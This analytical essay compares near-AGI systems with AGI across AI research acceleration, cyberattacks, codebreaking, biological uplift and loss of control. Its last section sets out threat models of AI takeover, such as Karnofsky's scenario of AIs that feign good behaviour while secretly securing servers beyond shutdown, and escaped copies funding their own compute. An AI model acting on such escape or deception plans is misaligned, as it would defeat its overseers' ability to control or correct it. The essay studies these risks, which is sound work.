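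Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

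Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the benchmarks have clear answers, and METR was unsure how far the result applies to less well-specified work.

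### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came mainly from people working with AI. Since no AI had replaced the researchers, it is evidence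 about near-AGI systems.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify.

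Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of exactly how AI speeds up research would be useful to competitors. But the published figures, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, are much weaker evidence than METR's conclusion suggests. Anyone who accepts the conclusion is mostly trusting METR's judgement of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to this. The other is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

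On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing is about where the company's research is going, while the earlier statement is about one model.

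It makes sense to count expectations because a company that waits for benchmark scores will discover an acceleration late. The scores show how fast research was going while a model was being developed. In another amendment eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards.

But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than an observation. The filing did not specify how large the expected acceleration would be, when it would happen or which models would produce it, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

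The observed figures were already close to the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed less than a twofold acceleration. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

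### Other explanations for the trend

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main reason. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did, and adds that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because that year's agents weren't good enough. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models across the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

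METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's pace will now level off, whereas a feedback loop should make it rise again. Another year of data would help distinguish the two.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make this less likely. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. If so, part of the measured acceleration was a one-off gain from building a bigger model.

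Computing power for experiments may also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

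Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed amount of compute, researchers would have to do 7.4 times as much work to make software progress three times as fast. If compute grew in proportion to their work, tripling both would be enough. AI would therefore have to contribute much less work to produce the same acceleration if compute were also growing.

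If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters more for policy and for the future, because governments can restrict chips and manufacturers can make only so many. Public data could help settle the question, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting three things, including how compute is allocated.

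### Scarce compute and diminishing returns

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this figure is consistent with models improving only twice as fast, although the two seem to conflict.

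Researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress. Estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3 each year, and chips and spending a factor of 3.75. Fitting two years of this progress into one would take a combined factor of about 127. If chips and spending still contributed 3.75, algorithms would have to contribute 34, which is a little more than three years of normal algorithmic progress. Cotra's own assumptions give a somewhat lower figure, two to three times the previous rate of algorithmic progress.

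Testing new algorithms also takes computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so with fixed compute, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour, as if every researcher could do ten days of work in one.

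The calculation makes the 12-fold figure more believable, but it also shows how much AI assistance a modest acceleration requires. Under the square-root rule, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take four times as much labour. AI companies can supply that labour by running more copies of their models, but those copies use chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

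Scarce compute also changes the condition for a feedback loop. If each doubling of ability doubles the amount of research labour but the number of chips stays the same, s is only √2 (about 1.41). The earlier example with a d of 1.5 then no longer accelerates, and its doublings take 12 months, then 12.7, then 13.5.

People who expect further acceleration reply that progress has sped up despite these limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence because bottlenecks are the main reason to expect a loop to fade. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, along with the estimates of algorithmic progress that could help outsiders work out d. A company could also avoid a bottleneck for a year by buying chips quickly and still hit it in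 the second.

### Research judgement

AI may also be poor at deciding which research is worth doing. In Epoch's test on real work, models stuck to their first attempts and missed important findings. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader said they had tested many more product ideas with AI's help but found good ones about as often as before.

Testing more ideas can partly make up for poor judgement about which ones to test. If one idea in 20 works, a team that tests 20 ideas a month can expect one success, and a team that tests 200 can expect ten without getting better at choosing. This works only if the extra ideas are as good as the first 20 and the team has enough chips to test them. It works badly for questions such as whether a new training method will succeed at full scale, because each test could cost many millions of dollars.

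A small experiment gives more direct evidence of how much newer models help. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this more reliable than asking people how productive they feel. But METR chose the goal, and participants could measure their progress by timing the script, so the experiment didn't test their judgement about what to work on.

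Suppose judgement turns out to be the last human step, and a research leader spends 5% of a project's time choosing its direction. By the speed-up formula, the project could then go at most 20 times faster, however fast AI became at everything else. Even so, a year of research would take less than three weeks at that limit.

### How much time would be left

Suppose a near-AGI system is four years of research away from AGI at the old pace. If progress stays at 1.4 times that pace, METR's figure for all developers, AGI is 34 months away. At twice the old pace, it is 24 months away.

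Now suppose the pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every six months. The first six months bring a year's worth of progress and the next six months bring two. The final year's worth takes six weeks, so AGI arrives after thirteen and a half months. Changes would come fastest in those last weeks, when people had the least time left to respond.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. These forecasts deserve some weight, partly because progress has already exceeded expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, the forecasts depend on several more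 doublings of the pace, and METR has measured only one so far.

Companies could also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September, during METR's investigation.

Outsiders may have less time than these figures suggest, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. If the public first sees a model three months after the staff do, and progress is four times as fast as before, the public is behind by what used to be a year of progress.

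Many protective measures would still take as long as they do now. A hospital that needed 18 months to replace its vulnerable computers would finish before AGI if progress stayed at twice the old pace. If the pace kept doubling every six months, AGI would arrive four and a half months before the hospital finished.

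## Misuse that needs only some human abilities

Large gains in output or research speed depend on AI doing almost every task involved. Misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, may require far fewer abilities. An AI that can't manage a shop might still be able to break into a bank's computers, and the criminal using it can do whatever else the crime requires.

### Breaking one link

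Jones argues that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do a lot of harm. In his example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if the AI knew little about banking or viruses.

An AI can be far too unreliable to run a hospital and still be likely to succeed in disrupting it. Suppose the hospital depends on 20 computer systems and can't treat patients normally unless they all work. Assuming the chances are independent, an AI with a 90% chance of running each system properly has only a 12% chance of running all 20, while an AI with just a 10% chance of breaking each system has an 88% chance of breaking at least one.

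The weak-link formula is similarly lopsided for a whole economy. If software earns 2% of income and σ is 0.2, an unlimited supply of software raises output by only 0.5%. Halving the supply multiplies software's term in the formula by 2⁴, or 16, so output becomes

(0.98 + 0.02 × 16)^(−1/4) = 0.94

of its previous level. That is a loss of about 6%, more than twelve times the largest possible gain. Losing nine-tenths of the software would cut output by 73%. To do that much damage over a year, however, attackers would have to keep most of a country's software out of action for the whole year, and victims usually restore their systems much sooner.

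In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest watching for three abilities instead of AGI: sophisticated hacking, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They worry that if capable AI hackers and virologists become widely available, terrorists could carry out attacks that only great powers could manage before. Automated AI research is dangerous because it could lead quickly to superintelligence. An AI could have any one of these abilities and still score badly on a broad test of general intelligence.

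### An attack is a chain too

Attackers also have weak links, because a serious attack usually takes many steps and failing at one of them may be enough to stop it. If an attack needs n steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step attack therefore succeeds about 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

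An attacker who can start again has much better odds. The probability that at least one of m independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m

With ten attempts, a 35% chance becomes almost 99%. The table applies the formula to an attack with ten steps.

| Chance of success at each step | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 70% | 3% | 25% | 94% |
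| 90% | 35% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and an AGI succeeds at each step 99% of the time and a near-AGI system 90% of the time. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the near-AGI system is 39% as likely to succeed as the AGI. With ten attempts, it is almost 99% as likely to succeed at least once. Whether a near-AGI system is almost as dangerous as an AGI therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. A system that succeeds at each step only half the time is not much of a threat with either one attempt or ten.

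The attacker may not even have to start over. If the AI notices a failed step and can repeat it once, a 90% chance of success at each step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Ord originally thought AI agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. If they get better at it, attacks could become much more reliable even if the AI is no more likely to get each step right the first time.

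### When another attempt doesn't help

The figure of almost 99% holds only if each attempt independently has a 35% chance of success. If the attack instead always worked on 35% of companies and never on the others, attacking the same company ten times would be no better than attacking it once. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, since an AI that lacks a particular skill will tend to fail at the same step every time.

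A thief who only wants money can get around this by attacking ten different companies, because the chance that at least one of them is vulnerable is again almost 99%. This doesn't help a spy who wants one particular company's designs.

Failed attempts can also alert the victim. If each failure has a 50% chance of leading the defenders to shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in is

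0.35/(1 − 0.65 × 0.5) = 52%

however many times the attacker is prepared to try.

Some attacks are hard to repeat because each attempt takes months, uses up scarce materials or might get the attacker arrested. Attacks on computers are often cheap and quick to repeat, while attempts to make a biological weapon are usually slow and expensive. The same AI could therefore pose most of the risk that AGI would pose in hacking, but only a small part of the risk that AGI would pose in biology.

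### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the attack would take people about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean the model succeeded at about 96.3% of the steps it tried. Attempts would then average about 18 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22, so the chain calculation is roughly right here. To finish the range 90% of the time, a model would have to succeed at 99.7% of the steps.

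The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network, and AISI deliberately left a way in. AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time AISI planted no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers had missed.

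AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. The table adds the times and costs that Constantin gives.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that an unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

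Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. This is more worrying than AI that only speeds up what criminals already do, because a company can fix every known weakness and still have some that nobody has found.

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have a 5% chance of doing as well. Even so, an AGI could hardly have improved on this result, except by being faster or cheaper. On this one test, then, GPT-6.2 Astra was about as dangerous as an AGI would have been, although it is well short of AGI and averaged only 65% when Epoch AI graded it on ordinary research work.

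### What the test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results show what a criminal could do after bypassing them, or with an equally capable model that had none. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

Because of a setup error, the models also began with more access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. They were in effect attackers who already had a foothold in the network, so the test is better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

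The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had automated defences, but nobody was watching the network or responding to suspicious activity. AISI therefore could not tell whether the models would have avoided detection or done lasting damage. A typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours, which should often be enough time for a team to notice it if somebody is on duty. The fastest run was short enough to start after the staff went home and finish before they came back.

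The effect of the network's size is less clear. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to work through but also fewer ways to attack. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than this test could measure.

Other tests show that some targets are still too hard for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test called FrontierCyber, in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so people's sense of difficulty isn't a reliable guide to what an AI can attack.

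AI's hacking ability has been improving quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and newer models have since beaten the projections. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

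### Attacks on real organisations

For much of 2026, there was little sign that AI had affected the number of cyberattacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Yet models from four companies had already got into some real systems during tests over the summer.

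Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical criminal. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

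These attacks did not depend on the original research that set the Astra models apart. Lower costs can increase crime even if AI is no better at hacking than the criminals. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and each one takes $1,000 of a person's time. A successful break-in costs $100,000 on average. If an AI with the same success rate does the work for $10 per attempt, the average falls to $1,000, and many companies that weren't worth attacking become profitable targets.

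The NCSC's evidence has limits too. A "marked rise" could mean 20% or a factor of five, and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. Factors other than AI may also have changed since September.

How soon criminals get something like Astra depends partly on downloadable models, because their users can remove any safeguards. In AISI's internal tests, these models were six to ten months behind the best models in 2025. AISI later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this did not show whether downloadable models would match Mythos Preview's more recent jump in ability. If the gap were six months, a company that needed 18 months to replace its vulnerable computers would be exposed for a year, even if it started on the day the best model came out.

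NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast doesn't depend on AGI arriving by then.

Today's best models probably already have most of the hacking ability that makes AGI dangerous to networks with ordinary defences and nobody monitoring them. The actual risk is smaller, because safeguards and limited access keep many criminals from using that ability. Today's models pose much less of AGI's risk to the best-defended targets, where an AI may have to solve something like an Elite challenge while a security team tries to stop it.

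### The HAWK signature scheme

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anybody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate US standard for signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK significantly.

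Claude found a flaw in the cryptographic algorithm HAWK that experts had missed during years of review. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half, and that finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

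Each extra bit of key strength doubles the number of operations an attacker needs, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from about 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code Anthropic published works only on a smaller version, HAWK-256, and should recover a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

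The researchers also used the model to improve an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the old one, but even an 800-fold speedup removes less than ten bits of strength. The attack also works only on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling, and those in everyday use have at least ten. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, describes the two results as very different in quality.

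Neither attack affected any system in use. The researchers found the flaw in HAWK while HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, so the discovery probably prevented harm. If HAWK had already been protecting software updates and a criminal had found the flaw first, the criminal might have been able to forge updates.

Codebreaking suits an unreliable AI unusually well because a single success can do great harm. If a model failed to break 99 encryption schemes but broke the hundredth, anyone could then reuse the method. A computer can also check whether a method recovers the key, so the attacker doesn't need to trust the AI's judgement.

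Mythos Preview therefore already had some of the codebreaking ability that people would expect from AGI. But HAWK was a relatively new scheme, and researchers have studied the ciphers in everyday use for much longer. The modest result on AES suggests that these ciphers are still much harder to break, so probably only a small part of the risk that AGI would pose to them is already present.

### Biological weapons

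Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work as well as knowledge. AI is already very good at answering written questions about that work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

AI can also help people who know little biology to answer such questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Despite the models' safeguards, the novices with AI did better than both the novices without it and experts. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the study did not test whether AI helps novices carry out experiments by hand.

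In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet only. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

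They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had no safety filters switched on.

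| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI was slightly less likely to finish the core tasks, but only nine people across both groups finished them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The difference in success at growing cells was also not quite statistically significant, though the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

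Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they did not plan it in advance. However, the AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

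### Why good answers were not enough

The models were less useful in the laboratory than their test scores suggested. They often gave incorrect genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Participants also had to learn physical skills, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

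Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but more than 90% didn't finish the core tasks. The formula for independent attempts is most misleading in cases like this, where another attempt can take days in a laboratory and somebody who lacks a skill is likely to repeat the same mistake.

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and suitable materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Companies that make DNA, for example, can screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

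In other ways, the trial made success harder. Participants had only eight weeks and couldn't ask another person for help, while a determined group could work for years and recruit people with different skills. The models are also more than a year old, so the results could understate how much current AI would help.

A small increase in probability matters if the harm is severe enough. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills ten million people. Making the attack 1.4 times as likely would add an expected 4,000 deaths a year. The trial can't rule out an effect of that size, or one several times larger.

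### Novices and experts

A trial with novices also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an expert has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps but only a 10% chance at the tenth, which is outside their speciality. The expert's chance of completing the project is about 4%. If AI raises the chance at the tenth step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%.

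A novice might have a 30% chance of success at every step. If AI raises that chance to 90% at two of the steps, the novice's overall chance also becomes nine times as high, but it only rises from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 19,000. AI could therefore be much more dangerous when used by an expert, even if it multiplied both people's chances by the same amount. But there are far fewer experts, and most of them already have careers and colleagues who might notice what they were doing.

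Even AGI would not remove every obstacle, because it can do only cognitive work. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of planning a project correctly, a 20% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials. The chance of doing all three is 0.2%. A weaker AI that made the planning perfect would raise it to 2%. An AGI that could also watch the novice through a camera and correct mistakes might raise the chance of doing the laboratory work to 60%, and the overall chance to 6%. The weaker AI would have about a third of the AGI's effect, although it was just as good at planning.

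In the hands of novices, the models of mid-2025 probably posed only a small part of the biological risk that AGI would. They could answer many of the questions an attacker might ask, but could not reliably turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The share could be considerably larger for current models and for experts, depending on how well AI can correct mistakes during an experiment and how much someone with good laboratory skills still needs to know.

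## Loss of control to systems no smarter than people

A criminal who uses an AI can do the parts of the job that the AI can't. An AI that acts against its developers has no such help unless it can recruit people, so it probably needs a wider range of abilities to do lasting harm. This is the main reason to think that loss of control depends on AGI even if misuse doesn't. Some people think it would take more than AGI, because they picture a superintelligence outwitting everyone.

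### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He left aside whether they would want to.

There could be a great many because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky used figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run a single copy for

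10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to 300 million copies running for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took 100 days and the developer kept the chips, it could run over a billion copies at once.

One reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that a company that could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project worked.

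In his main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while companies put them to work throughout the economy. Meanwhile, they look for a place to run servers where nobody will shut them down, for instance by persuading or paying people to rent property for them. They act openly only when people would lose a lot by attacking them. If companies chose to run very few AIs, an escaped AI would have plenty of other computers to rent or break into.

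Copies would also have some advantages over a human army. They could run faster on better hardware, and Genewein and colleagues note that each copy starts with everything the original has learned. Copies can pass on new experience much faster than people can teach each other.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it does assume AGI, since the AI copies he describes can do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely. Whether the argument also applies to near-AGI systems depends partly on whether large numbers of copies can make up for the abilities they lack.

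### How many copies could run now

High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents could run on the chips made with the memory expected to ship from 2025 to 2027. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This would take 33 million to 167 million agents, because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

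The estimate for the best models is lower than Karnofsky's 300 million, and it covers the whole industry rather than one developer. But the chips would exist almost a decade earlier than he assumed.

These estimates depend heavily on what counts as one worker. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI alone could run about 100,000 digital workers if each needed as much computing as a human brain, which Epoch put at 10^15 operations a second. Epoch's preferred method gave a count around 500 times higher.

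BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that the first AGI might be so expensive to run that the world would look almost the same at first. If the danger depends mainly on how many copies are running, a slightly weaker system that cost a hundredth as much to run could be more dangerous than the first AGI, because its developer could run 100 times as many copies on the same budget.

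*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the company's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. The result shows that large numbers of agents can achieve something together on a task with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check, but taking control from people would offer neither.

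### Falling costs

The number of copies could grow even if nobody built another chip, because AI keeps getting cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The fall was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. One possible reason is that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so some of the early fall would come from lower profits.

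Estimates also vary by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

Genewein and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that the cost of the computing itself falls fourfold each year, which would reduce the cost of a $1 billion workload to about $250,000 in six years. A 13-fold yearly fall would reduce it to about $200, but Roodman and Bye's own data suggests that such a fast decline wouldn't last six years for the same level of performance.

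Lower server costs could let an escaped AI support itself without becoming any smarter. Suppose a copy can earn $2,000 a month from online work but needs servers that cost $10,000 a month, so it soon runs out of money. If server costs fall 13-fold in a year, to about $770 a month, the copy can pay for itself and a second copy. If they fall fourfold a year, this takes two years.

The example assumes that the copy's earnings stay the same, which is unlikely. Once anyone can run the same AI for $770 a month, few customers will pay $2,000 for its work. The people trying to find and stop the copy would also have cheaper AI. Genewein and colleagues add that in contests such as cyber-defence, both sides may need the largest and most expensive models, so an old model that has become cheap might be of little use.

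### What numbers can't make up for

Copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the judgements of n copies is only as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. A million copies could still do a million separate jobs, but they would be little better than a small committee at deciding whether a plan was sound. People could also study one copy in a laboratory to learn how to trick the rest.

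Large teams also have trouble dividing up their work, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If the Navier–Stokes problem could be split without limit, 100 million agents would have solved it in about 32 seconds. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report arguing that limits of this kind could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated AI research. A takeover would probably involve more of these limits than mathematics does, because the AIs would have to wait for people to sign contracts, deliver equipment and build things.

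A plan is harder to keep secret when more copies are involved. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance each day of exposing the plan, a thousand copies would have about a 31% chance of being discovered within a year, while a million would have a 63% chance of being discovered on the first day. A small group would be much safer, but it would lose the advantage of numbers that Karnofsky's argument relies on.

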